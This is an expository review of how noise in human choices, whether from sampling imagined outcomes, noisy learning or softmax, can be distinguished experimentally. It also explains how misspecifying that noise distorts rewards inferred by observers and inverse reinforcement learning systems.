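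People rarely reverse their choice when one gamble is better in every respect. For example, a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10 is better than a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. In two studies of such pairs, people reversed their choice only 2.4% and 5.5% of the time. If lapses caused all of these reversals, people lapsed on between 1% and 3% of choices. Lapses at that rate would also cause reversals on 2% to 5% of the harder pairs, so they can explain at most about a third of the 14%. This estimate is approximate because the figures come from different experiments.

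The result is also hard to explain with softmax choice over expected value. The two gambles above differ in expected value by £1, and softmax with a fixed inverse temperature predicts as many reversals for them as for any other pair £1 apart.

Simple sampling does no better. A chooser who imagines one play of each gamble separately, and picks at random when the outcomes tie, takes the worse gamble 49% of the time. These errors can disappear if the chooser imagines a single draw that determines both outcomes, as with the two options that paid out on one coin toss.

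People may instead notice that one gamble is better and stop there. Sanborn and colleagues prefer the explanation that people apply a slightly different utility curve each time they choose, which needs no separate step for noticing. Every curve gives more money a higher value, so they all favour the better gamble, but different curves can favour different gambles when the pair is harder. This variation is computational noise, but the chooser doesn't need to imagine any outcomes.

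### Noise in combining evidence

Jan Drugowitsch and colleagues (2016) designed an experiment to separate the three kinds of noise. As Sanborn and colleagues describe it, people saw a series of tilted striped patterns, each giving evidence about which of several categories was correct, and then chose a category. The researchers varied the number of patterns and the number of categories.

Varying the number of tilted patterns people see before each decision separates noise in the response from noise in the reasoning. A slip in the response happens once per decision, so it is the same size after two patterns as after eight. If each update of the evidence adds its own independent error, the total error grows with the square root of the number of patterns, so it is twice as large after eight patterns as after two. Misperceiving a tilt also adds an error for each pattern, but it changes the evidence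 for all the categories in a coordinated way, while errors in updating affect each category separately. Varying the number of categories therefore helps distinguish the two. In model comparisons, errors in updating explained nearly all of people's departures from ideal reasoning.

People can also depart from ideal reasoning without any noise, by consistently applying a slightly wrong rule. To check for this, the researchers showed people exactly the same series of patterns more than once. Suppose someone answers a certain kind of series wrongly 30% of the time. A fixed rule would lead them to give the same answer each time they saw the same series, whereas random noise that was equally likely to mislead them on every series would make two answers agree only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. About two-thirds of the errors that arose in the reasoning were random.

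This is strong evidence that much of the noise arises before the choice, at least when people have to combine several pieces of evidence. The experiment also rules out differences between people as the main cause, because it compares each person's own answers to the same series. But it does not show that people were sampling. The model adds a normally distributed error to each update, and that error could come from imprecise neurons, fading memory for earlier patterns, or considering a few hypotheses at random.

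*Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* recommends testing each decision rule both with and without imprecision, because people can reason imprecisely whether they follow the rules of probability or use a shortcut. Many studies compared a perfectly precise ideal reasoner with a shortcut, and so could not tell a wrong rule from a right rule applied imprecisely. The same applies to sampling models, since a model whose only noise comes from sampling may fit choices worse than softmax merely because people sometimes press the wrong key.

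Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, separated noise in what people see from noise in how they combine it. In six experiments, people judged the average tilt of an array of striped patterns. Lower contrast made each pattern harder to see, and more varied tilts made the average harder to work out. People adjusted well to low contrast, but when the tilts varied more, they were too confident and neglected what they knew about which answer was more common. The researchers attribute this to people being unaware of the noise in their own reasoning.

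A sampling account would predict much the same. Someone who looked at three of the patterns and ignored the rest would get a noisier average when the tilts varied more, and might not know how much they had missed. This resembles the finding that small samples make choices between gambles feel easier. The experiments don't show whether people ignore some patterns or use them all imprecisely.

### Noise in learning and noise in exploring

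The same question arises when people learn which option pays best by trying each one. Charles Findling and colleagues (2019) studied a task in which the payoffs drifted over time, so people had to keep updating what they thought each option was worth. Researchers usually model choices in such tasks as exact learning followed by softmax choice, so when someone picks the option that has been paying less, they attribute it to exploration or error at the moment of choice.

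Findling and colleagues found that the best model had noise in each learning update, in proportion to the update's size. Suppose a person values an option at 50 points, receives 70, and normally moves halfway. The exact new value is 60, but the person might arrive at 57 or 64. If the option had paid 52, the exact new value would have been 51 and the error a tenth as large on average. In this model, most choices of the lower-valued option come from noisy learning rather than a wish to explore.

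Noise in learning lasts longer than noise in choice. A person who overestimates an option's value because of noisy learning keeps favouring that option until later payoffs correct the estimate. Under softmax, each round's noise is new. Noisy learning therefore produces lasting errors, like those of someone who keeps a sampled hypothesis. The two could still differ, since a noisy learner's estimates drift a little with every payoff, while a person with a sampled hypothesis changes their mind all at once.

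Samuel Gershman (2018) tested a more specific prediction of sampling in this kind of task. Suppose that a person thinks option A pays 2 points more than option B on average, but is unsure about both. One way to choose, which statisticians call Thompson sampling, is to draw one possible average for each option from the person's beliefs and take the larger. If the beliefs are bell-shaped, with average values m and standard deviations s, then

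P(A) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is again the cumulative normal probability. With standard deviations of 3 and 4, the person takes A 66% of the time. After more experience, when the standard deviations have shrunk to 0.6 and 0.8, they take it 98% of the time. Softmax with a fixed inverse temperature depends only on the 2-point gap, so it gives the same percentage in both cases.

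People might also add a bonus to an option they know little about, because trying it would teach them something. If they are equally unsure about both options, the bonuses cancel and their choices don't change, whereas a sampler's choices still become more random. If only B is uncertain, a large enough bonus makes people choose it more than half the time even though they think it pays less. Under Thompson sampling with bell-shaped beliefs, people would choose the option they think pays less at most half the time.

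In two experiments, Gershman found that people leaned towards the option they knew less about, and that the value gap affected their choices less when they were more uncertain overall. A model that combined a bonus for uncertainty with sampling fitted best. Softmax with a fixed inverse temperature predicts neither effect, so this is among the more direct evidence that the randomness of choices depends on something other than the value gap.

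Noisy learning could explain the second effect instead. People are most uncertain at the start, which is also when each payoff changes their estimates most. If errors in learning grow with the size of the update, early choices will be more random even if people never sample from their beliefs. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to vary uncertainty without changing how much people had just updated their estimates, for example by telling them in advance how much the options' averages tend to differ. Some of the randomness may also be deliberate, since trying the apparently worse option can lead to better choices later. That reason doesn't apply to a single choice, such as one between the bridge and the tunnel.

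### Games

Economists have turned both softmax and sampling into theories of how people play games, so the two can also be compared using games. In a quantal response equilibrium, every player makes a softmax choice given how often the others choose each action. In an action-sampling equilibrium, players judge all their actions against the same small sample of opponents, and in a payoff-sampling equilibrium they judge each action against a separate small sample. In all three, the frequencies people respond to must be the ones their responses produce.

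A simple game shows why the theories are hard to separate. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first player earns 4 points if both choose heads, 1 point if both choose tails and nothing otherwise. The second earns 1 point whenever the choices differ. In the Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the first player chooses heads half the time and the second 20% of the time.

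| | First player chooses heads | Second player chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 20% |
| Action sampling, two observations | 62% | 38% |
| Quantal response, β = 1 | 72% | 39% |

Both theories predict that the large prize draws the first player towards heads, and that the second player chooses heads far more often than in the Nash equilibrium. Their predictions differ by ten percentage points for one player and hardly at all for the other. Researchers fit both the number of observations and β to the data, so it takes a lot of play to tell which theory is right.

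Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura (2008) ran twelve games with two players and two actions, using 108 separate groups of eight people who each played 200 rounds against randomly changing opponents. Of the five theories they compared, impulse balance equilibrium, in which players weigh up the gains they missed in earlier rounds, described play best, followed in order by payoff sampling, action sampling, quantal response and the Nash equilibrium. On this ranking, both sampling theories described people's play better than quantal response, the softmax model.

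Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree (2011) reanalysed the data and corrected errors in the calculations. The Nash equilibrium still fitted worst, but the other four theories then did about equally well. Impulse balance also has loss aversion built in. When Brunner and colleagues added loss aversion to the other theories and tested them on earlier experiments, those theories did better than impulse balance.

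After the correction, these games no longer favour sampling over softmax. They were always poorly suited to finding the source of the noise, because the theories predict only the average frequency of each action. A frequency of 62% could come from people who each choose heads 62% of the time, or from a group in which some always choose heads and others mostly choose tails. People also learn over 200 rounds, so the average mixes early and late play. A more direct test would use each player's own history. If players respond to a few remembered actions, whether they choose heads should depend on which actions they saw recently, beyond what those actions add to the overall frequency.

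### Which numbers appear together

Mezzadri and Woodford's number-averaging experiment, in which people did little better than chance unless numbers of similar size appeared together, comes closer to locating the noise. Its design also limits two of the usual rival explanations, misreading and lapses. Half the participants saw each pair for 0.5 seconds and half for 0.9 seconds, and their accuracy was 63% and 64% respectively. If people had been misreading the numbers, the extra time should have helped more. The researchers also included easy questions and excluded the six people who got fewer than 80% of them right, so frequent lapses can't explain the results for the remaining 106.

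Mezzadri and Woodford drew the numbers from seven equal bands between 12 and 88. In one of the mismatched conditions, each number from one sequence appeared with a number from the next band up, except that the number from the top band appeared with one from the bottom band. One sequence therefore had the larger number in six of the seven pairs, by about 11 each time, and the other had the larger number in one pair, by about 65. These differences nearly cancel, so the right answer depended on where the numbers fell within their bands. A person who counts how often each sequence has the larger number always chooses the one that is larger in six pairs, while a person drawn to large differences chooses the other. Both are right half the time, which explains why accuracy fell so close to chance.

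In Mezzadri and Woodford's models, each difference counts in proportion to its size raised to a power. A power of 1 means exact adding, and 0 means counting wins. The researchers sorted the participants into two groups by their patterns of answers. In one group of 52 people, everyone's best-fitting power was between 0 and 1, and for some it was near 0. A power near 0 is close to the win-counting of decision by sampling, although here people compared the numbers on the screen with each other, not with amounts from memory. In the other group of 54, many people had powers slightly above 1, so large differences counted for a little too much.

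Most people in both groups also seemed to have more noise when the differences were large. This could mean that people compare distant numbers less precisely. It could also mean that they forget some pairs. Suppose a person remembers each pair with probability π, independently of the others, and scales up the total to allow for the missing ones. If d₁ to d₇ are the differences within the pairs, the noise in the estimated total has the variance

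((1 − π) / π) × (d₁² + … + d₇²)

In one of the models that Mezzadri and Woodford fitted, the variance is proportional to the sum of the differences raised to a power estimated from the data. When that power is 2 and all pairs count equally, their formula is the same as this one. The fitted powers were mostly between 0 and 4, so they neither confirm this formula nor rule it out.

The two explanations differ in the direction of the errors. Imprecise comparison adds noise that is equally likely to favour either sequence. A person who forgets pairs will usually forget one or more of the six small differences but remember the large one. If π is 0.8, that person chooses the sequence with the single large win about 70% of the time, even when the totals are equal. Fitting a model without forgetting to these choices would give a power above 1, as in the second group. Asking people afterwards which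 pairs they remembered would help test the forgetting explanation.

Sanborn and colleagues point out that quite different kinds of noise can produce almost the same choices between two options, so they give more weight to experiments in which people estimate a number. They report that errors in these experiments include more very large ones than a bell curve would produce, and that the errors drift slowly, as when people repeatedly estimate a time interval. Sampling that moves in small steps with an occasional large jump can produce both patterns, while independent noise at the moment of response produces neither.

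Changes in attention and tiredness could also produce these patterns. Both change slowly, which would make neighbouring errors alike, and a few moments of complete inattention could cause the very large errors. Sanborn and colleagues also developed several of the sampling models they favour. A stronger test would check whether one set of parameters for a person predicts the size of their errors, how slowly those errors drift and how much they change when the person has more time to think.

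## What an observer must compute, and what goes wrong with the wrong model

To work out how likely a choice is under a given reward, an observer who assumes softmax needs only one formula and the value of each option. If the chooser samples, the observer sees the choice but not the outcomes that came to mind, and has to allow for all the outcomes that could have:

P(choice | reward, k) = Σ P(s₁) × … × P(s_k) × W(choice; s₁, …, s_k)

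The sum covers every possible sequence of k samples. W is 1 if the choice does best on those samples under the reward in question, and 0 if another option does better. If the choice ties for best, W is 1 divided by the number of tied options.

For a series of choices, the observer also needs to know how long samples last. If the chooser draws new samples for each choice, the observer can compute the probability of each choice separately and multiply them. If one set of samples lasts for several choices, as for the person in the wrong corridor, the observer has to compute the probability of the whole series given each possible set, then average over the sets, weighting each by its probability.

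### When a formula is available

For a gamble that pays one prize or nothing, only the number of wins among the samples matters, so the binomial distribution does the adding. Let p be the chance of winning and u(x) the chooser's utility for x points, with u(0) = 0. The chooser gambles if the share of imagined wins is above u(sure amount)/u(prize), so

P(gamble) = Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k − j), summed over every j above k × u(sure amount)/u(prize)

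plus half the matching term if some j equals the cut-off exactly. The chooser's utility affects the answer only through this cut-off. In the frequent-win gamble (an 80% chance of 4 points against a sure 3), the cut-off is 0.75 for someone who values every point equally, so four wins out of five are enough. With square-root utility it is 0.87, and all five have to be wins. The first person gambles 74% of the time and the second 33%. An observer who thinks the two equally likely and sees one acceptance should now be 69% confident that the chooser values every point equally.

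Gambles with more outcomes need the multinomial distribution, and the number of terms grows quickly. With ten possible outcomes and ten samples, there are ten billion sequences, though only 92,378 sets of counts. Many other samplers have no convenient formula, such as people who move from one idea to a neighbouring one or imagine whole plans. The observer can still write a program that imitates such a chooser and run it many times.

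### Simulating choosers and counting

The obvious way to estimate the probability of an observed choice under a candidate reward is to simulate M choosers with that reward and count how many make the same choice. If m of them do, the estimate is m/M, which is right on average. To get the probability of a series of choices, the observer multiplies the estimates for each choice. If no simulated chooser makes one of the observed choices, the estimate for the whole series is zero, however well the candidate fits the rest.

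Observers usually add log probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. A common fix is to use log((m + 1)/(M + 1)), where m is the number of matches among M simulated choosers. This estimate is always finite but biased. Suppose a choice has a probability of 1% under some candidate reward and the observer simulates ten choosers. Most of the time none match, and the estimate is log(1/11) = −2.4, when the true value is −4.6. The estimate therefore penalizes the candidate too little for a choice it makes very unlikely, and this bias favors wrong hypotheses most.

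van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma (2020), in *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling*, compare this to losing 100 times in a row on a slot machine. The player can tell that the chance of winning is probably below 1%, but not whether it is 0.1% or 0.01%. That hardly matters for deciding whether to play on, but the logarithms are far apart. They calculate that a single choice with a probability below 1/(2M) can shift the total by a point or more. Researchers often treat a difference of 5 to 10 points as strong evidence for one model over another, so a handful of surprising choices can reverse a conclusion.

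### Inverse binomial sampling

Their remedy is to let the number of simulations vary. For each observed choice, the observer simulates one chooser after another until one makes the same choice. If the match comes on the Kth attempt, the estimate of the log probability is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1))

or 0 if the first attempt matches. The mathematics goes back to work by Haldane in 1945 and de Groot in 1959.

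Here is a short run for a candidate who values every point equally and draws five samples. The real chooser took the frequent-win gamble once, refused it once, and took the rare-win gamble (a 10% chance of 32 points) once.

| Observed choice | Simulated choosers' imagined plays | K | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the frequent-win gamble | 4, 4, 0, 4, 4 (takes it) | 1 | 0 |
| Refused the frequent-win gamble | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 (takes it); 4, 0, 4, 4, 4 (takes it); 4, 4, 4, 0, 4 (takes it); 4, 0, 4, 0, 4 (refuses) | 4 | −1.83 |
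| Took the rare-win gamble | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 (refuses); 0, 32, 0, 0, 0 (takes it) | 2 | −1 |

The total is −2.83. The binomial formula gives the exact answer, −2.53.

The estimate is right on average for a simple reason. The term 1/j enters the sum only if the first j simulated choosers all fail to match, which happens with probability (1 − p)^j, where p is now the probability of the observed choice. The average estimate is therefore

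−[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

and this is the standard series for the natural logarithm of p. The variance is the same series with the denominators squared and the signs positive. It never exceeds π²/6, so the typical error on one choice is at most 1.28, however unlikely the choice.

The estimate is still noisy. For 100 choices between evenly matched options, a single run is typically off by about 7.6 points, and the observer would have to average 58 runs to reduce the typical error to one point. Fixed counting can be less noisy if M is chosen well. Van Opheusden and colleagues argue that bias does more damage than noise because it grows in proportion to the number of choices, while random error grows only with the square root. They also point out that averaging over runs or people reduces random error but not bias.

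They tested inverse binomial sampling and fixed counting on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. In the first test, a simulated person judged 600 times whether a striped patch leaned left or right, and sometimes guessed. Inverse binomial sampling recovered the amount of visual noise with an average of 2.2 simulated answers per judgment. Fixed counting made large errors with fewer than 20, and needed about 100 to estimate the rate of guessing without much bias. In the second test, the simulated person played a four-in-a-row board game by searching ahead, and no exact formula gives the probability of each move. Fixed counting underestimated the noise in the player's evaluations even with 100 simulated moves per position, while inverse binomial sampling estimated it accurately with a quarter as many. But the two methods did about equally well at estimating how often the player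 overlooked features of the board.

van Opheusden and colleagues recommend using an exact formula wherever there is one, and using simulation to check it for mistakes. Their method also needs a simulator that can produce one choice at a time, given everything that came before. That is a problem when samples persist. A student who applies one sampled rule to 128 amoebas gives 128 linked answers, and the observer would have to simulate students until one matched them all.

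### Why the cost multiplies

A choice with probability p takes 1/p simulated choosers on average. If the candidate is correct, a choice between two options takes two simulations on average, because each option comes up with probability p and then needs 1/p simulations. Wrong candidates take more simulations because they make the observed choices unlikely. A choice that a candidate makes only 1% of the time takes 100 simulations on average, and the program never stops if the candidate never makes the observed choice. For example, a simulated chooser who judges two options on the same imagined coin toss never takes the one that pays less on both sides, but a real person might do so by accident. Adding a small chance of a random response to the model prevents this problem, as does abandoning a candidate once its total falls below some floor.

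An observer can sometimes reuse the same simulations for more than one candidate. If people imagine a gamble's outcomes in proportion to their probability, their preferences don't affect what they imagine, so the observer can draw one large set of imagined plays and score it under every candidate reward. The observer can also use the first three of ten samples to simulate someone who draws only three. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) reuses computation in the same way for planning. A search that deepens step by step passes through every smaller search budget, so the observer can evaluate all the budgets with the computation needed for the largest.

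None of this helps with different rewards if the reward affects what comes to mind, because each candidate reward then needs its own simulations. Someone who wants the printer imagines routes to it, and under utility-weighted sampling a change in utility changes which outcomes a person imagines. With 1,000 candidate rewards, 200 observed choices, two simulated choosers per choice and five sampled plans per chooser, the observer has to generate two million plans. At a tenth of a second each, this takes 56 hours, and more if the observer also estimates the length of the planning or averages over several runs.

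Softmax also requires computation in such settings. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that an observer who assumes nearly optimal behaviour has to work out the best plan for every possible goal in advance, which is impractical in all but the simplest problems. A model of a chooser who plans only a little ahead can take less computation, because the observer has to extend the hypothetical plans only as far as the person has gone.

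### Risk aversion that isn't there

Given these costs, an observer might settle for softmax and hope that the difference is small. Suppose the chooser values every point equally and decides from five samples, and so takes the frequent-win gamble 74% of the time and the rare-win gamble 41%. The observer assumes softmax choice with a utility of x^a for x points. To match both percentages, a and β have to satisfy

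β × (0.8 × 4^a − 3^a) = 1.03

β × (0.1 × 32^a − 3^a) = −0.37

where the numbers on the right are the log odds of gambling. The solution is a = 0.964 and β = 6.42. As with a chooser who imagines only one play, a is below 1, so the observer wrongly concludes that the chooser dislikes risk. The fit is exact, so no test on these two gambles can reveal the mistake, and watching the same two choices another thousand times only makes the observer surer.

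Even with an exponent as close to 1 as 0.964, the fitted utility curve undervalues long shots. A one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 points is worth 10 points to this chooser, but the curve gives it a value of 7.7. A machine that used the curve to trade on the chooser's behalf would sell that gamble for 8 points, 2 fewer than it is worth to the chooser.

The error shows up in a third gamble, which pays 32/9, or about 3.56 points, with probability 0.9, so its expected value is again 3.2. Four wins out of five average only 2.84, so the chooser gambles only when all five samples are wins, which happens 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. The fitted softmax predicts 75%. An observer considering both models would need about 47 choices on this gamble, on average, for the evidence to favour sampling by 20 to 1. The next table adds an even chance of 6.4 points, which also has an expected value of 3.2.

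| Chance of winning | Prize | Five-sample chooser gambles | Fitted softmax predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.56 | 59% | 75% |
| 80% | 4 | 74% | 74% |
| 50% | 6.4 | 50% | 67% |
| 10% | 32 | 41% | 41% |

No choice of a and β can match the middle column. When all the gambles have an expected value of 3.2, the expected utility of a gamble with winning probability p is 3.2^a × p^(1 − a). This rises steadily with p if a is below 1 and falls if a is above 1, but the sampler's percentages rise and then fall. A curve with a separate free value for every prize could match all four rows, but it would also fit the sampling noise and could predict badly for a prize it wasn't fitted to.

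The size of the error depends on which gambles the observer sees. The softmax model again matches perfectly when fitted to the 80% and 90% gambles alone, but now with an exponent of 8.1, which describes someone who would value an even chance of 100 points or nothing at 92 points. So the same risk-neutral person looks slightly cautious in one experiment and reckless in another.

Power utility could be partly to blame, because it can mislead an observer even when nobody is sampling. Sung and Wincelberg note that an analyst who saw only Anne's and Bob's choices at tripled stakes would still estimate that Bob is more tolerant of risk, although he takes the safe option more often. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, think such criticism has sometimes gone too far, because it isn't clear that a more cautious person should choose the safer option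 more often in every pair. They show that some of the models economists use pass a weaker test. But replacing the power curve with a better-behaved one wouldn't solve the problem with the sampler, whose utility has no curve.

### The wrong kind of noise and the wrong amount

If an observer's model has the right kind of noise but the wrong amount, the error does little harm. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong inverse temperature only changes the scale of the inferred rewards.

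Assuming the wrong kind of noise does more damage. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared simulated observers who knew how a chooser departed from perfect choice with observers who always assumed softmax. Wrongly assuming softmax did far more harm than any difference between types of irrationality. For example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they can't see as far as a larger one, and the softmax observer infers that the small reward must be nearly as good. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives a similar case, in which a shopper can't judge the cheaper of two packages on its merits and a robot concludes that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case it describes, the robot takes the person's choice to be the worst one available under their true reward and moves strongly towards the opposite reward.

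Sampling often leads an observer with the wrong model to mistake the effect of a small sample for a preference. Of the choosers who imagine five plays of the rare-win gamble, 59% never imagine the win, so they compare 3 points with nothing. An observer who thinks they compared 3 points with the gamble's expected value of 3.2 has to attribute their refusal to their tastes.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if they are chosen to do as much harm as possible. It also identifies assumptions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. The exponents of 0.96 and 8.1 suggest that an observer can't count on this limit, even with ordinary-looking gambles.

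The errors can also change the inferred order of a person's preferences. In Xing's (2026) *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, an observer fits softmax to choices between pairs, a standard way to train AI systems on human judgments. People agree that A is better than B and B is better than C, but some comparisons are easier than others. They choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60%, and B over C 88%, so the majority is right for every pair. But if the observer sees each pair equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the fitted rewards rank B first. This can happen with samplers too, because the spread of the payoffs makes some comparisons noisier than others, and a single β can't capture that.

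Xing looked for signs of such inconsistency in 15,001 votes comparing pairs of language models, and found that a single score per model could not fully explain them. The misfit was small, though, and pooling people with different tastes could also have produced it.

### Real risk aversion that a sampling model misses

An observer who wrongly assumes sampling can make the opposite mistake. Suppose someone has the utility curve x^0.964 and makes softmax choices with a β of 6.42. They take the frequent-win gamble 74% of the time and the rare-win gamble 41% of the time. An observer who assumes five samples can fit these rates perfectly by assuming that the person values every point equally. The same machine would now not sell the long-shot ticket for 8 points, although its owner would gladly do so.

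An observer who models sampling correctly can still miss a much stronger dislike of risk when the samples are few. Suppose two people each draw three samples. One values every point equally, and the other has square-root utility, so an even chance of 100 points or nothing is worth only 25 points to the second person. Both take the frequent-win gamble only if all three samples are wins, and the rare-win gamble if at least one is. They therefore both take the frequent-win gamble 51% of the time and the rare-win gamble 27% of the time, so the observer cannot tell them apart by repeating these two questions.

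When a chooser draws a single sample shared by all the options, they pick whichever option pays most in that imagined case. Any utility curve that rises with the payoff therefore predicts the same choices, so an observer who assumes one sample can learn nothing about the chooser's attitude to risk from any question.

### Data that separate the number of samples from the reward

Repeating one question gives the observer only one percentage, which is not enough to determine both k and the utility curve. The payoffs have to vary. One simple design keeps the frequent-win gamble and changes the sure amount:

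| Sure amount | 3 samples, every point equal | 3 samples, square-root utility | 5 samples, every point equal | 5 samples, square-root utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 99% | 94% |
| 2 | 90% | 51% | 94% | 74% |
| 3 | 51% | 51% | 74% | 33% |
| 3.5 | 51% | 51% | 33% | 33% |

The percentages fall in steps. Their possible levels depend only on the number of samples, k, so with three samples the percentage is always 99%, 90% or 51%. The utility curve determines the sure amounts at which the drops happen. An observer with enough data could therefore infer k from the heights of the steps and the utility curve from their positions. Real people probably don't take the same number of samples each time and sometimes press the wrong key, both of which would blur the steps.

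Varying the spread of the payoffs helps when the steps are too blurred to see. With many samples, the percentage of gamble choices falls smoothly as the sure amount rises, and by the normal approximation its slope is proportional to √k divided by the gamble's standard deviation. The observer knows the standard deviation in points, so if the person values each point roughly equally, the observer can compute k from the slope and the gamble's worth to that person from the sure amount at which they gamble half the time. Comparing gambles also tests the sampling account. The rare-win gamble has six times the standard deviation of the frequent-win gamble, so the sampling account predicts that its curve is one-sixth as steep, while softmax over expected value predicts that both curves are equally steep.

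Repeated choices show whether the variation is within a person. If 74% of a crowd take the frequent-win gamble, they could be five-sample choosers, who would change their answer 39% of the time when asked again, or people with fixed opinions, who never would. Asking again works only if people don't just remember what they said. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* describes a way around this for questions about causes, which is to put the same problem into different stories, ask about interchangeable parts of the same causal structure, and have people judge both how likely something is and how likely it is not. People may also reuse their samples for a while. If ten quick repetitions all rest on the same five imagined plays, they count as one observation, and an observer who treats them as ten will be much too confident.

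Time limits change the number of samples a person draws but should not change their utility. The two three-sample choosers above choose at the same rates until they get more time. If both then draw five samples, the one who values every point equally goes from 51% to 74% on the frequent-win gamble and from 27% to 41% on the rare-win gamble, while the one with square-root utility falls to 33% and 8%. Softmax with a β that grows with time could not reproduce the rise from 27% to 41%, because a higher β only pushes choices further from 50%.

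This only works if time affects nothing but the number of samples, which may not be true. Busemeyer's students seem to have relied less on an initial leaning towards or away from the sure option when they had longer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) similarly assumes that a person pursues the same reward however many steps ahead they look. Problems that differ in difficulty can be used in place of time limits. In an example from Jacob and colleagues, an agent goes to its favourite goal when the route is easy to find and settles for another when the search is harder, although the best route takes the same effort in both cases. An observer who models the search can conclude that the agent stopped planning before it found the route. Softmax over the true values can't explain the switch, because those values haven't changed.

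An observer can't infer preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the noise. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) proves that response times can replace those assumptions if they meet a simple condition. The proof relies on people choosing faster when the options seem further apart to them. Someone who always imagines five plays may take equally long whatever outcomes they imagine. Since they turn down the rare-win gamble 59% of the time, an observer using this method would then wrongly conclude that they prefer the sure 3.

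Response times add information that choices lack when the link between speed and difficulty holds. Xing analysed 31,854 judgments by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave almost no information about how different the bars were (0.0001 bits), while the response time gave 0.035 bits, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when they differed most. An observer would still need many judgments, since even the response time gives very little information about each one.

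The fact that people are more accurate when they take longer doesn't identify the kind of sampling they use. According to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, its full model, three simplified versions of it and Wald's rule of waiting until one option is far enough ahead all reproduce that pattern. Comparing the speed of mistakes and correct answers is more informative, because only the full model of these five can produce both mistakes that are slower than correct answers and mistakes that are faster.

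## Attempts to infer goals and rewards with agents that sample or search

An observer that models how a person plans has a better chance of telling a planning failure from a preference. Since 2015 researchers have built several such observers, which differ in what they treat as random: how long the person searches, what the person remembers, or only the final action. None of the observers described here models people with the k-sample rule, and most still use softmax for the final action.

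### False beliefs and temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modelled a person walking to lunch who may wrongly believe that a restaurant is open and may care too much about nearby rewards. A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k sets how impatient the person is.

Suppose that k is 1, so that Alice divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of steps to it. She values a doughnut at 60 and a vegetarian lunch at 100. She starts six steps from a doughnut shop and nine steps from the vegetarian café, and the shop is on the way to the café. At the start, the doughnut is worth 60/7 ≈ 8.6 to her and the lunch 100/10 = 10, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the shop, the doughnut is worth 60 and the lunch, still three steps away, is worth 100/4 = 25, so she goes in. Someone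 who foresaw this might take a longer route that avoids the shop.

The observer model calculates the exact probability of the observed steps under many combinations of utilities, beliefs, impatience, foresight and inverse temperature. In one test, a person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once, and the model assigned a 59% probability to the person preferring the café. An observer model that didn't account for impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

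The model still uses softmax at every step of the walk, and the chooser doesn't sample anything. A false belief can last for the whole walk, so the model can represent someone who goes down the wrong corridor. But that person would hold the same belief the next day, whereas a sampler might then recall the layout correctly. The conclusions also depend on how much softmax noise the observer expects. The observer could not tell from Alice's detour alone whether she was tempted or her choices were very noisy. When Evans and colleagues gave high noise a lower prior probability, the probability that the doughnut-eater preferred the café rose above 59%.

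Evans and colleagues judged the model by comparing its inferences with people's. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so an even split is also possible. Another 120 people rated temptation as the best explanation of a walk like Alice's, but only after seeing earlier walks that suggested she liked the café. People who had not seen those walks more often explained her route by a false belief or a liking for that particular doughnut shop. Agreement with human judges shows that the model's inferences about Alice resemble people's, but both could be wrong. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard among their priorities.

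According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, the 2015 workshop paper *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* models a short-sighted chooser who gives no weight to rewards beyond a fixed horizon. This model poorly describes someone who needs a key to open a door and reach a gem. If the gem is beyond the horizon, the modeled chooser has no reason to pick up the key.

### Inverting an unfinished search

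Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed Sequential Inverse Plan Search (2020) for problems of that sort. They removed softmax from the final action. The modelled agent searches for a route until a random search budget runs out, walks to the most promising place it has found, and then searches again from there.

The budget is the number of positions that the chooser examines, and it follows a negative binomial distribution. In the main tests, the chooser carried on after each position with a probability of 0.95 and stopped at the second failure to carry on, so

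P(budget = n) = (n + 1) × 0.95^n × 0.05²

The average budget is 38 positions. About 10% of budgets are below 10, and 3% are above 100.

The order of the search is also random. Ordinary A* always looks next at the position with the lowest estimated total cost, f, which is the cost of getting there plus an estimate of the cost still to come. In this version, the chooser looks at a position with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ). This is the softmax formula again, but applied to which position the chooser considers next instead of which step it takes. In the main tests γ was 0.1. If costs are whole steps, a position that looks one step worse is then about 22,000 times less likely to come next, so nearly all the variation between simulated choosers with the same goal must have come from the budget and from ties.

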